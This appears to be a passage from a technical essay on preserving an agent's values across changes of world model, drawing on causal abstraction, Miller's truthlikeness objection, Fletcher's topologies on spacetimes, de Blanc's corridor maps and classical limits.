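A coarse intervention often corresponds to many detailed ones. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70 °F. Someone could do this by warming the room evenly, or by superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70 °F. They suggest averaging over the ways someone is likely to carry out the intervention, since a heater with a fan usually spreads the heat. Rischel and Weichwald similarly point out that whether total cholesterol is a good substitute for its two components depends on which diets people use to change it.

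Averaging is reasonable for a scientist, but it weakens the guarantee for an agent that looks for unusual ways to reach its goal. An agent that valued only the average temperature might superheat one corner if that took less energy. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors across environments and interventions, and assigns probabilities to the interventions. An error of zero then guarantees a match only for a set of interventions with probability 1, so an intervention with probability zero could have any result.

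An agent might need to keep only part of its old model. According to *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), a coarse model can be a valid abstraction for one query without being valid for others. For instance, a model of a room might correctly predict whether heating makes it warm, but not how long the warmth lasts. If the agent's utility depends only on whether the room is warm after heating, the model needs to be valid only for the first query.

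Causal abstraction maps a detailed model to a coarse one, and it works best when the new model refines the old one. One such case is the El Niño study that Beckers and colleagues use as their main example. Researchers started from detailed measurements of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific and learned a coarse model in which one state corresponded to El Niño. The coarse model was only approximately right, but an agent that wanted to prevent El Niño could use the map between the models to find which patterns of sea temperature to avoid. An agent that wanted to be at absolute rest could not do the same after adopting special relativity, because no state of the new model would map to its goal.

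The error also leaves out interventions that the old model can't describe. An agent that learns nuclear physics might discover how to turn other elements into carbon. If its old model treated the elements as fixed, no old intervention corresponds to this one. Even if the error were zero for every old intervention, the agent's goal of making diamonds might not translate correctly to the carbon it can now create.

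## Whether any distance avoids favouring one representation

Each distance in the last three sections requires a choice beforehand, such as a discount, a penalty for confusing two readings, or a list of permitted relations. Such a choice is arbitrary if describing the same world in different words changes which models count as close. Philosophers of science have known since the 1970s that one natural way of measuring closeness has this fault.

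### The weather example

Karl Popper wanted to show that science can make progress even if all its theories are false, which requires some false theories to be closer to the truth than others. One way to measure closeness is to count a theory's errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes an objection to this measure that David Miller raised in 1974.

Suppose the weather can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, and that today it is hot, rainy and windy. Miller introduces two new words. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, so hot rainy weather and cold dry weather both qualify. It is "arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. The words hot, minnesotan and arizonan distinguish the same eight kinds of weather as before, but they reverse the order of the theories:

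| Theory | Hot, rainy, windy? | Errors | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan? | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| B | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| C | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. The definitions of the new words contain "if and only if", but so do definitions in the other direction: "rainy" can be defined as "hot if and only if minnesotan". Someone who grew up with the new words could therefore call "rainy" contrived for the same reason we might call "minnesotan" contrived.

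The choice of vocabulary can also change an agent's values. Suppose the agent's old model allowed only hot, rainy and windy weather, with utility 1, and cold, dry and still weather, with utility 0. Its new model adds cold, rainy and windy weather, and the agent gives each new state the utility of the nearest old one. In the original vocabulary, the new state differs from the first old state in one term and from the second in two, so it gets utility 1. In Miller's vocabulary, it differs from the first in three terms and from the second in two, so it gets utility 0.

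Lipschitz constants also change with the vocabulary. Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility each for heat, rain and wind. One step in the original vocabulary changes its utility by 1. In Miller's vocabulary, the best and worst weather are one step apart, so the constant rises from 1 to 3.

Redescription doesn't affect plain continuity in the weather example, because a finite set of weather states has only isolated points in either vocabulary. With quantities that vary continuously, a redescription can also change the topology. For example, suppose heaters have success rates from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A heater's shifted rate is its success rate plus 0.5, minus 1 if the sum is 1 or more. The shifted rate carries the same information as the ordinary one. But heaters that succeed 49% and 50% of the time have shifted rates of 0.99 and 0, while heaters that succeed 99% and 0% of the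 time have shifted rates of 0.49 and 0.50. If we measured distance by shifted rates, a continuous rule could value heaters that succeed 49% and 50% of the time very differently.

### Distances that survive every redescription

We could try to avoid favouring any vocabulary by accepting only distances that are the same in all of them. If the distance between two weather states depends only on the number of features in which they differ, then for it to be the same in Miller's vocabulary, one difference and three differences must count alike. A third vocabulary uses hot, minnesotan and windy. Theory A makes two errors in these words, so one difference and two differences must count alike as well. These two redescriptions therefore make all distinct states equally far apart.

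Suppose the states are bare, meaning they have nothing attached to them except their names, and every permutation of them leaves the distance d unchanged. Then all distinct states are the same distance apart. For any two distinct states a and b, and any two distinct states c and e, some permutation sends a to c and b to e, so d(a, b) = d(c, e). If this shared distance is positive, every state is isolated and every rule is continuous. If it is zero, a continuous rule has to treat all states alike.

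A topology that doesn't come from a distance doesn't help much. *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis* describes the two extreme topologies: one makes every set of points open, and the other makes only the empty set and the whole space open. It also describes the cofinite topology on the whole numbers, whose non-empty open sets are those that leave out only finitely many numbers. Every permutation of the numbers also leaves this topology unchanged, but any two of its non-empty open sets overlap. Only constant rules are continuous in it, because a continuous rule that gave two numbers different utilities would produce two non-empty open sets that don't overlap.

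No other topology does better on an infinite set of bare states. Suppose a topology is unchanged by every permutation of the states, and some non-empty open set leaves out as many states as there are in total. Then some permutation fixes one member of the set and moves the rest into the part left out. The set and its permuted copy are both open and share only the fixed state, so that state is isolated. Further permutations show that every other state is isolated too. If no non-empty open set leaves out that many states, any two non-empty open sets overlap, and only constant rules are continuous.

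*Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis* defends similarity against the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". It shows that similarity has a rich mathematical theory. But the theory starts with a set of objects and a relation that specifies which of them are similar, and it does not determine which relation to use.

World models assign probabilities to states, and we can compare these probabilities without favouring a vocabulary. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to the eight kinds of weather. The total variation distance between their forecasts is the same in Miller's words as in the original ones, because renaming an event doesn't change its probability. A forecaster who moves 1% of the probability from rainy weather to dry weather has made a small change in both vocabularies. The permutation argument still applies to forecasts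 that are certain of a single outcome, so a forecast certain of A, one certain of B and one certain of C are all at distance 1 from a forecast certain of the truth.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence also stays the same however the outcomes are renamed. Yet in the burst pipe example, it was infinite when the total variation distance was tiny. So rejecting distances that depend on names still leaves more than one to choose from.

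### What each distance holds fixed

A useful distance has to hold something fixed besides the bare states. The distances in the last three sections hold different things fixed, and the agent's situation supplies only some of them:

| Distance | What it holds fixed | What the agent's situation can supply | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions under the worst policy | Actions, readings, and a horizon or discount | Actions and readings, from its body; the discount, if it has one | A horizon for an agent that doesn't discount |
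| Predictions under an average policy | The same, and a weight for each policy | The same | The weights |
| Bisimulation | Actions, a distance between readings, and a discount | Actions and the discount | The distance between readings |
| Armstrong's length of a relation | The permitted relations between worlds | Any record of how the new model grew out of the old one | Which other relations to permit |
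| Conceptual distance | The logic, and what counts as one step | Its current vocabulary, as a starting point | The logic and the steps |
| Gromov's distances | Distances inside each model, on a common scale | The number of actions between two states | The kind of internal distance and the scale |
| Causal abstraction error | Interventions, and a distance between outcomes | What it can do, and its old utilities | Weights for different ways of carrying out an intervention |

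A distance that comes from the agent's situation isn't arbitrary in the sense of Miller's example, because changing it means changing something in the world. Suppose an agent has one switch each for temperature, rain and wind. Going from the true weather to A takes one press, and going to C takes three. In Miller's vocabulary, pressing the temperature switch changes all three descriptions, but it is still one press. Counting presses therefore gives the original order of the theories whichever vocabulary the agent uses.

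A second agent has switches for rain and wind, but its third switch changes the temperature, the rain and the wind together. It reaches A in three presses and C in one, so its distances match those in Miller's vocabulary. The two agents' distances differ because the agents have different abilities, not because they use different words.

This makes the distance objective, but not a good guide to values. If the first agent bought the second agent's third switch, C would move from three presses away to one. It would be odd if buying a switch changed how much the agent valued any kind of weather, but this could happen to an agent that translated its goals by matching each new state with the nearest old one.

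Weights on policies are harder to justify. The agent could use the policy it currently follows, but that policy depends on its values, and the vault example showed that an average can hide a very important difference. The distance between readings is also largely a matter of choice. A camera's construction determines which images it can produce, but not whether a picture of a cold room is closer to a picture of a warm one or to a picture of a fire.

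The value of the discount γ makes no difference to plain continuity, as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1. Every such γ gives the same topology, because a sequence of models approaches M in the discounted predictive distance exactly when d_T shrinks to zero for every finite horizon T. This holds because every finite horizon has positive weight, and the horizons beyond a late enough point have almost no total weight. A similar argument works for bisimulation.

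Lipschitz constants depend on the discount, and the agent's own discount is the natural choice. The bound Ferns and colleagues proved on differences in value still holds if the distance uses a higher γ than the agent's, because raising γ never makes the distance smaller, but it can fail if the distance uses a lower one. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another gives nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 values them at 10 and 0, a difference of 10, but a bisimulation distance with γ = 0.5 puts them only 2 apart. If an agent doesn't discount its own future, someone else has to choose the discount for the distance.

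### No single topology for relativity

Physicists face a similar choice in general relativity. The theory describes a possible universe as a spacetime, which is a set of points with a metric that determines lengths, durations and the paths of light. This metric belongs to each universe and does not measure the distance between universes. Stephen Hawking proposed that a property of a spacetime can be physically significant only if it is stable, meaning that all sufficiently similar spacetimes share it. Whether a property is stable therefore depends on the topology used to define "sufficiently similar". Fletcher (2014), in *Similarity, Topology, and Physical Significance in Relativity Theory*, argues that no topology is right for every purpose.

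*Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2015) builds on examples by the physicist Robert Geroch. One common topology, the open or Whitney topology, lets us set a separate tolerance at each point of spacetime and make it shrink as fast as we like towards infinity. Multiplying every value of the metric by 1.000001 only changes the units of measurement, as the paper points out. But if the tolerance at distance x from some starting point is 1/(1 + x²), a change of one part in a million exceeds it beyond x = 1,000. A factor closer to 1 still exceeds the tolerance, only further out, so a smooth change of units counts as a series of jumps in this topology.

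The problem arises generally for spacetimes of infinite extent. Fletcher (2015), in *Definitions and Contextualism for Topologies on the Space of Spacetimes*, cites a theorem that a sequence of spacetimes converges in the open topology only if its later members match the limit exactly outside some bounded region. Geroch also gives an example of a sequence that should approach the flat, empty spacetime of special relativity but doesn't under this topology.

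The compact-open topology handles both examples correctly because it compares spacetimes only on bounded regions, but this also means it ignores whatever happens far enough away. We could place a closed timelike curve, a path on which a traveller would return to their own past, outside any region we check. Fletcher shows that, in three or more dimensions, every spacetime therefore has arbitrarily close neighbours in this topology that contain such curves. So no spacetime, including the flat one, is stably free of them.

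A compromise would be to set one tolerance for the whole of spacetime, measured with an auxiliary yardstick that the theory of relativity doesn't supply. Fletcher proves that all yardsticks give the same topology if the spacetime is compact, which roughly means finite in extent. If it isn't compact, then for every yardstick there is another that gives a conflicting topology, so that some changes are small under each but not under the other.

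Fletcher concludes that no topology does everything physicists want, and that the research question should determine the choice. The open topology, or something like it, suits questions about the whole of spacetime, and the compact-open topology suits questions about bounded regions. This view, which he calls methodological contextualism, doesn't make the choice a matter of taste. In *Similarity Structure on Scientific Theories*, Fletcher (2018) stresses that justifying a similarity structure raises philosophical difficulties and is not just a technical convenience.

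### How far the argument carries over

The same conflict arises for the predictive distances, with late times in place of distant regions. Without a discount, any two coins with different biases are at distance 1, just as the open topology separates a spacetime from a slightly rescaled copy. With a discount, a dam that bursts late enough adds almost nothing to the distance, like a time loop outside the region we check. As the burst comes later and later, the models approach one in which the dam holds forever. An agent's expected utilities jump in the limit if it considers a flood equally bad whenever it happens, but not if it discounts floods along with everything else. So the agent's goals can guide the choice between these distances, as the research question does for Fletcher.

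But Fletcher's argument concerns a topology that has to determine, all at once, which sequences converge, which families of spacetimes vary continuously, which properties are stable and which are typical. A test of continuity for values needs only some of these. Fletcher proves that the compact-open topology agrees exactly with Geroch's natural geometric definition of a continuous family. His argument therefore leaves open whether one topology could be best for translating values, even if it would be no use for defining stability.

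The agent is worse off than the physicist in another respect. Fletcher compares metrics on a fixed set of points and sets aside spacetimes with different underlying structures, but the main difficulty in translating values is that the set of states changes. A physicist can also state a question about time loops before choosing a topology, whereas an agent that has just discovered nuclear physics faces the circularity described earlier, because it needs the translation to find out which differences between nuclei matter to its goal.

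### Natural properties

Miller's opponents have a more ambitious answer, which is that some properties are genuine features of nature and others are artificial combinations of them. If hot, rainy and windy are genuine and minnesotan is not, we should count errors in terms of hot, rainy and windy. The metaphysician David Armstrong (not the Armstrong who wrote about generalised models) holds that we discover which properties are genuine through developed science, and that our best guess comes from the basic terms of our best physical theory.

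The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that we might never know which vocabulary to use. Suppose all we learn is that it is rainy. If the original vocabulary is the right one, theory A must be closer to the truth than theory B, because they agree about everything else and A is right about the rain. In Miller's vocabulary this doesn't follow, and if the weather is hot, rainy and windy, B is closer. One reply is that there may be evidence about which properties are genuine, such as whether they take part in causal relations. We could then give each vocabulary a probability and average the distances. With a probability of 51% for the original vocabulary and 49% for Miller's, the average distances of A, B and C from the truth in that weather are 1.98, 2 and 2.02. The averages change smoothly with the evidence, but they hardly distinguish the theories when the evidence is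 this balanced.

Barnes also proposes that scientific progress can consist in better approximate causal explanations, instead of theories that are closer to the truth, so that a change of language no longer affects whether science has progressed. This resembles the case of the agent with switches, whose abilities determined which weather was close.

Natural properties would help against vocabularies like Miller's, but they would not remove Fletcher's problem, because physicists already agree on the basic vocabulary of general relativity. The open and compact-open topologies compare the same metrics on the same points, but they differ in how they combine the differences at separate points into an overall comparison. A list of natural properties doesn't determine how to combine them.

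Natural properties also need not be the ones that matter to an agent. People care about homes, promises and money, none of which appears among the basic terms of physics. Under a distance that gave weight only to properties like mass and charge, rearranging a faraway cloud of gas could count as a larger change than destroying someone's home. And an agent that used its best current theory to choose the properties would have to choose them again after each ontological crisis, just when it needed the distance to judge its translation.

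The philosopher Pavel Tichý defended error-counting by denying that Miller's two vocabularies can be translated into each other. He held that a possibility gets its identity partly from its neighbours. "Cold, rainy and windy" is next to "hot, rainy and windy", but their supposed translations, "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan" and "hot, minnesotan and arizonan", are not next to each other. So at least one of these translations must pair two different possibilities. This removes the contradiction, because the two counts are no longer about the same possibilities. But Tichý's view is hard to accept for classical mechanics, which physicists normally treat as one theory whether its basic terms are mass and position or mass and momentum. If he is right, an agent that switched between these versions might have no exact way to carry its goals over, even though it could define every term in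 one version using the terms of the other.

### A topology from logic

Mormann argues in *Truthlikeness for Theories on Countable Languages* that logic fixes the topology on theories and that only the choice of distance is conventional. Plain continuity would then be free of convention, since it depends only on the topology.

He starts with a language that has a list of basic sentences p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. A complete theory assigns true or false to each of them. Two complete theories are close if they agree on a long initial stretch of the list. Miller's trick keeps p₁ and replaces each later sentence pₙ with "p₁ if and only if pₙ". Two theories that agree on the first hundred old sentences also agree on the first hundred new ones, and vice versa. The topology therefore stays the same, even though the number of errors a theory makes may change completely.

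Mormann also considers incomplete theories, which leave some sentences undecided. He argues that there is a distance that fits the topology and also respects logical strength, meaning that if theory A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, the distance from A to C is the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Many distances meet these requirements, and there is no logical reason to prefer one, so Lipschitz constants would still depend on which distance is chosen by convention.

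In Mormann's topology, every sentence divides the complete theories into two separate groups, because theories that disagree about a sentence can never come arbitrarily close. Suppose one sentence is "the heater's success rate is at least 0.9". A rule that makes the agent love warmth when this sentence is true and hate it when it is false is then continuous, although continuity was supposed to exclude such erratic rules. The sentence is false at a rate of 0.8999 and true at 0.9, and the logic contains no information about the two rates being almost equal. The topology favours no vocabulary among those that can define each other's terms, but only by ignoring how close two quantities are.

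### Shortest programs

Another way to avoid choosing a vocabulary is to measure how long a program must be to compute one model from another. K(M | N) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a description of M when given a description of N. The distance between the models is the larger of K(M | N) and K(N | M). A program can define any words it needs, so using a vocabulary like Miller's shouldn't change the distance much.

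A distance based on program length depends on the machine that runs the program. By a standard theorem, replacing one universal machine with another changes no distance by more than some constant c, because we can put an interpreter for the first machine in front of every program. The constant depends on the two machines and not on the models. If c is 1,000 bits, the distance between models that are a million bits apart changes by at most 0.1%. But models that are ten bits apart on one machine could be much further apart on the other, and continuity depends on small distances.

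For any two models M and N, we can design a machine that puts them one bit apart. If a program starts with 0, the machine swaps M for N or N for M. If it starts with 1, the machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as usual. Other distances grow by at most one bit. The difference between one error and three in the weather example could easily be smaller than the constant, so a change of machine could erase it too.

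An agent could use its own processor as the reference machine, which would at least tie the choice to its situation. But a hardware upgrade could then change which translations of its goals count as good. Program lengths are also whole numbers of bits, so any two models are either at distance zero or at least one bit apart. As with the conceptual distance, plain continuity then only restricts how values change between models at distance zero.

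Even with an agreed machine, a short program can describe a large change. Changing a heater's success rate from 0.90 to 0.10 makes it nearly useless, but takes about as many bits as changing the rate to 0.89, which hardly anyone would notice.

### Continuity under several distances at once

If no distance is clearly the right one, we could require a rule to be continuous under all of them, but that is often much too strict.

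A rule is continuous if, for every open set of utility functions, the models that the rule sends into that set form an open set. For the rule to be continuous under several candidate topologies on the same models, these sets of models must be open in every candidate. *Mathematical Aspects of Similarity and Quasianalysis* notes that the intersection of several topologies is itself a topology. So a rule is continuous under every candidate exactly when it is continuous under their intersection. The intersection has fewer open sets than the candidates, so fewer rules are continuous under it.

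Suppose we require a heater's utility to be continuous in both the ordinary success rate and the shifted rate. The shifted rate places a heater whose success rate is just below 1 next to one that never works, so utility must return to its starting value as the success rate approaches 1. This rules out an agent that simply prefers more reliable heaters, because its utility rises from 0 to 1.

If we allow every possible redescription of the success rate, the intersection of all the resulting topologies is unchanged by every permutation. It has no isolated points, since the ordinary topology has none. By the earlier argument, only constant rules are then continuous, so the agent could never respond to how well the heater works.

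A shorter list of serious candidates would exclude the shifted rate, but the requirement can still be strict. Models at distance zero under any one candidate must get the same values. For example, two theories that gave a heater success rates of 0.9 and 0 were at conceptual distance zero, so if conceptual distance is on the list, a continuous rule must give them the same values. If M and N are at distance zero under one candidate, and N and P are at distance zero under another, then all three must get the same values, even if M and P are a positive distance apart under both candidates.

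Sometimes one candidate distance is coarser than the others, and requiring continuity under all of them is the same as requiring it under the coarsest. This happens with prediction distance and bisimulation distance when models have no actions, their states have visible labels, and the discount is below 1. If the starting states of two such models are close in bisimulation distance, we can match their random histories closely, so their predictions are close too. Any rule that is continuous under prediction distance is therefore also continuous under bisimulation distance, and requiring both is the same as requiring the first. The agent then has to treat models with the same predictions alike, so it cannot care whether a coin had already landed before anyone uncovered it.

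We could instead call a change small only if it is small under every candidate distance. With two distances, this means using the larger of the two for each pair of models. This is a weaker requirement, since any rule that is continuous under either distance is also continuous under the larger one, and two models need the same values only if both distances between them are zero. For the nested pair, the requirement is equivalent to continuity under bisimulation alone, so the agent can care about the covered coin again.

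The weaker test has the opposite weakness, because a single distance that isolates every model makes every rule pass. Conceptual distance nearly isolates every model. With it on the list, the rule that reverses the agent's wishes at a success rate of 0.9 could pass whenever the theories on the two sides weren't definitionally equivalent, even if their predictions were almost identical.

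## Chains, loops and limits of models

The continuity condition compares an agent's values under neighbouring models. But an agent that keeps learning may revise its model thousands of times, and some revisions, such as discovering a fifth cell, don't look like small steps.

### A path from four cells to five

A path between two models is a family of models, one for each t from 0 to 1, that changes continuously from the first model to the second. We can build one between de Blanc's two corridors by using five cells throughout. Cells 1 to 3 always behave as they do in the five-cell corridor, and the other two depend on t:

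| | Looks like the right end | Moving right leads to | Moving left leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | with probability 1 − t | cell 5 with probability t, otherwise cell 4 | cell 3 |
| Cell 5 | always | cell 5 | cell 4 with probability t, otherwise cell 3 |

At t = 1, the model is the five-cell corridor. At t = 0, cells 4 and 5 are both copies of the old right end, so the model is at distance zero from the four-cell corridor under both the prediction distance and the bisimulation distance. The probabilities change steadily with t, so the models form a path under either distance as long as we discount the future.

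There is no path under some other distances. Conceptual distance takes only whole-number values, so nothing lies between two theories one step apart. Without a discount, the predictive distance between any two models in the family is 1, as it was between any two heaters with different success rates.

Suppose the agent wants to stand at the right end, as before. Cell 5 always looks like the right end, so we can give it utility 1 throughout. Cell 4 has to go from utility 1 at t = 0 to utility 0 at t = 1. A graded map can give cell 4 a weight of 1 − t on the old right end and t on old cell 3, so its utility falls smoothly as 1 − t. An all-or-nothing map sends cell 4 either to the old right end or to some other old cell, so its utility is either 1 or 0 and has to jump at some t. De Blanc's maps can be graded, but the best one isn't guaranteed to change smoothly along the path.

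The agent's behaviour can still switch suddenly under the graded map, as Berge's theorem allows. If each attempt to leave cell 4 carries a penalty of 0.01, trying to reach cell 5 becomes worthwhile once t exceeds 0.1.

A path alone does little to constrain the values at its ends. For example, a rule could gradually move the agent's utility from the right end of the corridor to the left end as t rises. The rule would be continuous, but after discovering a fifth cell the agent would want to stand at the wrong end.

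### Many small steps

If a rule V assigns values to each model regardless of how the agent reached it, the Lipschitz condition keeps the values under the first model M₀ and the last model Mₙ within K · d(M₀, Mₙ) of each other, whatever models come between them.

An agent that discards each old model as it goes can't use such a rule. It has to translate its latest utility function into the next model, then translate the result into the one after that. If each translation changes its values by at most K times the size of the step, the total change is at most

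K · [d(M₀, M₁) + d(M₁, M₂) + … + d(Mₙ₋₁, Mₙ)],

which is K times the length of the path. With K = 1, a thousand steps of size 0.001 are enough to take a utility from 1 to 0, even if the last model is very close to the first.

The path can be long even when the agent is learning only one number. Suppose it estimates a heater's success rate by the share of trials that worked, and the true rate is 0.9. The nth trial moves the estimate by about 0.18/n on average. Between the 100th trial and the millionth, these movements add up to about 1.7, although the estimate typically ends up within a few hundredths of where it was. With more trials, the total grows without limit, because the sum of 1/n does. So an agent that translated its values after every trial would have no useful bound on how far they could drift, and no guarantee that they would settle.

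If the agent instead translated only each time the number of trials doubled, the steps from the 100th trial onwards would add up to about 0.06 on average, however many trials followed. An agent that has to translate step by step should therefore translate rarely, or keep its original model and always translate from that.

### Two states that trade places

Values can drift even if every translation is a perfect one-to-one match. Suppose the world has a red lamp and a green lamp, and is permanently in one of two hidden states, c or d. In state c, the red lamp lights with probability 0.5 + 0.1 cos θ and the green lamp with probability 0.5 + 0.1 sin θ. In state d, the probabilities are 0.5 − 0.1 cos θ and 0.5 − 0.1 sin θ.

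| θ | Red and green lamps in c | Red and green lamps in d |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
| 90° | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| 180° | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 |

The agent starts at θ = 0° and assigns utility 1 to c and 0 to d. Its model then changes in steps of 10°. No probability changes by more than 0.018 in any step, and the best match always pairs c with c and d with d. The utilities never jump or blend together.

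At 180° the model is the same as at the start, except that the names c and d are swapped. But the agent now prefers the state in which the red lamp lights 40% of the time. If it had compared the last model directly with the first, it would still prefer the state in which the red lamp lights 60% of the time.

A rule that depends on neither the route nor the names avoids this reversal, but under it the agent has to prefer c at 0° and d at 180°. If the agent's utilities change continuously in between, it must be indifferent between the two states at some angle.

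The trouble arises because the loop has at its centre a model in which every lamp probability is 0.5, so c and d behave exactly alike. If we can shrink a loop to a single model without passing through any model where c and d behave exactly alike, following the best match around that loop brings the values back unchanged.

### Round trips between the corridors

Blended maps cause a different problem. Suppose an agent with the four-cell model gives utility 1 to cell 2 and 0 to the others. It switches to the five-cell model and back, translating its utilities each time with de Blanc's published maps.

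On the way out, the agent uses φ. New cell 2 gets utility 1 and the new middle cell gets 0.503, which is its weight on old cell 2. On the way back, the agent uses φ⁻¹. Old cell 2 has weight 0.715 on new cell 2 and 0.270 on the middle cell, so its utility is

0.715 × 1 + 0.270 × 0.503 = 0.851.

Old cell 3 has weight 0.283 on the middle cell, so it gets 0.283 × 0.503 = 0.142. Further round trips make the two cells more alike:

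| Round trips | Utility of cell 2 | Utility of cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.565 | 0.397 |
| 10 | 0.468 | 0.454 |
| 12 | 0.451 | 0.454 |

After twelve round trips, the agent has the same model it started with, but it now slightly prefers cell 3, although it originally cared only about cell 2. The reversal comes from small asymmetries in the published maps. With the symmetrical maps described earlier, the gap between the two cells shrinks by 29% on each trip but never changes sign.

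De Blanc also prints the product of the two maps, which should show these results directly, but one entry is wrong. The weight of old cell 3 on old cell 1 after a round trip should be about 0.001, not 0.137. With the printed value, the weights for cell 3 add up to 1.136 instead of 1. The error doesn't affect this agent, but an agent that valued the left end would seem to start valuing cell 3.

The loss depends on the goal. A utility of 1 on the right end is unchanged after any number of trips to the four-cell model and back. But if an agent starts with the five-cell model and values only the middle cell, then after one trip cells 2, 3 and 4 have utilities of 0.270, 0.276 and 0.283, so it already prefers cell 4.

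Some loss is unavoidable on that last trip, because four numbers can't record every possible assignment of utilities to five cells. A round trip starting from four cells can be lossless if each old cell maps to a single new cell, which maps straight back. De Blanc's criterion rejects this mapping because no old cell would map to the middle new cell, and the old model would give zero probability to some moves that the new one predicts. The criterion also doesn't directly penalise a poor round trip.

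### What would make the route irrelevant

Continuity therefore doesn't make an agent's values independent of the route it took between models. That requires a separate condition on the translation maps. Write φ(B→A) for the map that sends states of model B to states of model A. For any three models A, B and C, we need

φ(C→A) = φ(B→A) ∘ φ(C→B),

and the map from any model to itself must leave every state where it is. The agent then gets the same utilities for C whether it translates from A directly or goes through B. If C is the same model as A, the condition says that a round trip through B changes nothing.

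This condition can hold exactly only if every map matches states one to one, which rules out models with different numbers of states. If a map spreads one state's weight over several others, no second probabilistic map can reverse it without error in both directions.

We could require only that different routes give the same result for the agent's actual utility function. The agent that wants to stand at the right end passes this test on trips between the two corridors, but the one that wants to stand in cell 2 fails. We could also allow a small error, since maps that are close in total variation distance give similar utilities when the original utilities are bounded.

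An agent that always translates from its original model doesn't need the condition, because it never chains its maps. De Blanc's suggestion that programmers translate a utility function into every possible model in advance has this advantage. But a direct translation between two very different models may have to rely on structure alone, while a chain of small revisions can preserve evidence about which state became which. In the example of the two lamps, if c was the state in which some past event had happened, the agent was right to follow it all the way round the loop.

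### Singular limits

In physics, some new theories contain a parameter, and the old theory is supposed to appear as that parameter goes to zero. In quantum mechanics, the parameter is Planck's constant, ħ, which sets the size of quantum effects. In relativity, it can be the square of the ratio of a typical speed to the speed of light. If values change continuously as the parameter approaches zero, goals stated in the old theory's terms should survive almost unchanged when the parameter is small.

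This assumes that the limit is well behaved. A limit is singular if something about the system changes abruptly when the parameter reaches zero. For example, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has two solutions for every small positive ε. At ε = 0.01, they are about 0.99 and −101. As ε shrinks, the first approaches 1 and the second goes to minus infinity, so only one solution remains at ε = 0.

The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that the limit from quantum to classical mechanics is singular. According to *'Formal' vs. 'Empirical' Approaches to Quantum-Classical Reduction* (2015), he cites the failure of a correspondence between quantum wavefunctions and certain surfaces in the space of classical positions and momenta. He concludes that classical mechanics isn't a limiting case of quantum mechanics, and that we can't use bridge principles to derive its laws from quantum ones either. If he is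 right, an agent that adopted quantum mechanics could not rely on a bridge principle to carry over a goal about classical particles.

When two waves interfere, the brightness at position x may be proportional to 1 + cos(x/ħ), in suitable units. As ħ shrinks, the bright and dark bands get narrower but the contrast between them stays the same, so the brightness at most points doesn't approach a limit.

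Some people extend this argument to relativity. Relativistic spacetime has a single metric that measures both time and distance, while the geometric version of Newton's theory has a separate structure for each. Newton's theory also has absolute simultaneity, which relativity lacks. However, *Theories between theories* (Batterman 1995) treats the step from special relativity to Newtonian mechanics as a regular limit and contrasts it with the quantum case.

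### The Newtonian limit as convergence

Fletcher (2014), in *Similarity and Spacetime*, makes the Newtonian limit precise by placing both theories in one larger collection of models, which the physicist Jürgen Ehlers called the frame theory. Each model has separate measures of time and distance, and a number κ that is positive in general relativity and zero in the geometric version of Newton's theory. In flat spacetime, the measure of time is

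dt² − κ(dx² + dy² + dz²).

As κ goes to zero, each coefficient changes smoothly, but the number of terms drops from four to one at κ = 0. So the structure can change in kind at the limit without a jump in any coefficient.

Fletcher rescales the unit of distance along with κ, so that every model has the same speed of light and a smaller κ means slower objects. Without this rescaling, letting κ go to zero would seem to require an ever faster speed of light, and we would learn nothing about a world where that speed is fixed. At a tenth of the speed of light, an object's momentum is about 0.5% more than Newton's formula gives, and at a hundredth it is about 0.005% more.

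Whether the limit exists depends on the topology. Ehlers effectively required the models to converge at each point of spacetime separately. Fletcher shows that this is too weak by adding to the measure of time a spike that gets taller and narrower as it moves towards t = 0. At each point, the spike eventually disappears. But a clock that runs from t = 0 to t = 1 passes through the whole spike, so the time it records approaches about 3.5 instead of the Newtonian value of 1. Fletcher's formula leaves out a square root, which makes the recorded time grow without bound.

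He therefore suggests the compact-open topology, which compares models over whole bounded regions and so rules out the family with the spike. Flat relativistic spacetime still converges to its Newtonian counterpart under this topology. Under the open topology, no family of relativistic spacetimes of infinite extent has a Newtonian limit, because relativistic and Newtonian metrics never match exactly, even far away. Whether the limit counts as singular therefore depends partly on what we require to converge. Fletcher (2019), in *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, ties the choice of topology to the measurable quantities that Newton's theory should approximate well.

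Fletcher conjectures, but does not prove, that every Newtonian spacetime is a limit of relativistic ones. Vigneron (2022), in *Non-relativistic regime and topology*, finds that Einstein's equation has a non-relativistic limit only if space has a Euclidean topology. Here "topology" means the overall shape of space, not a standard of closeness.

### The classical limit again

In the quantum interference example, the brightness at a single point doesn't converge, but the average brightness over any fixed interval approaches 1. A detector has some width, so its reading converges.

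*Is the classical limit “singular”?* (2021) argues that the classical limit doesn't block a reduction of classical to quantum physics. It uses a method called strict deformation quantization, which describes a system by its measurable quantities and lets the rules for multiplying them vary with ħ. In quantum mechanics the order of multiplication matters, and in classical mechanics it doesn't. *Classical Limits of Hilbert Bimodules as Symplectic Dual Pairs* (2024) explains that the difference between the two orders shrinks to zero as ħ does, and that the geometry of the classical theory can be recovered from the quantum structures at positive ħ. How much order matters therefore changes continuously, although whether it matters at all changes only at ħ = 0.

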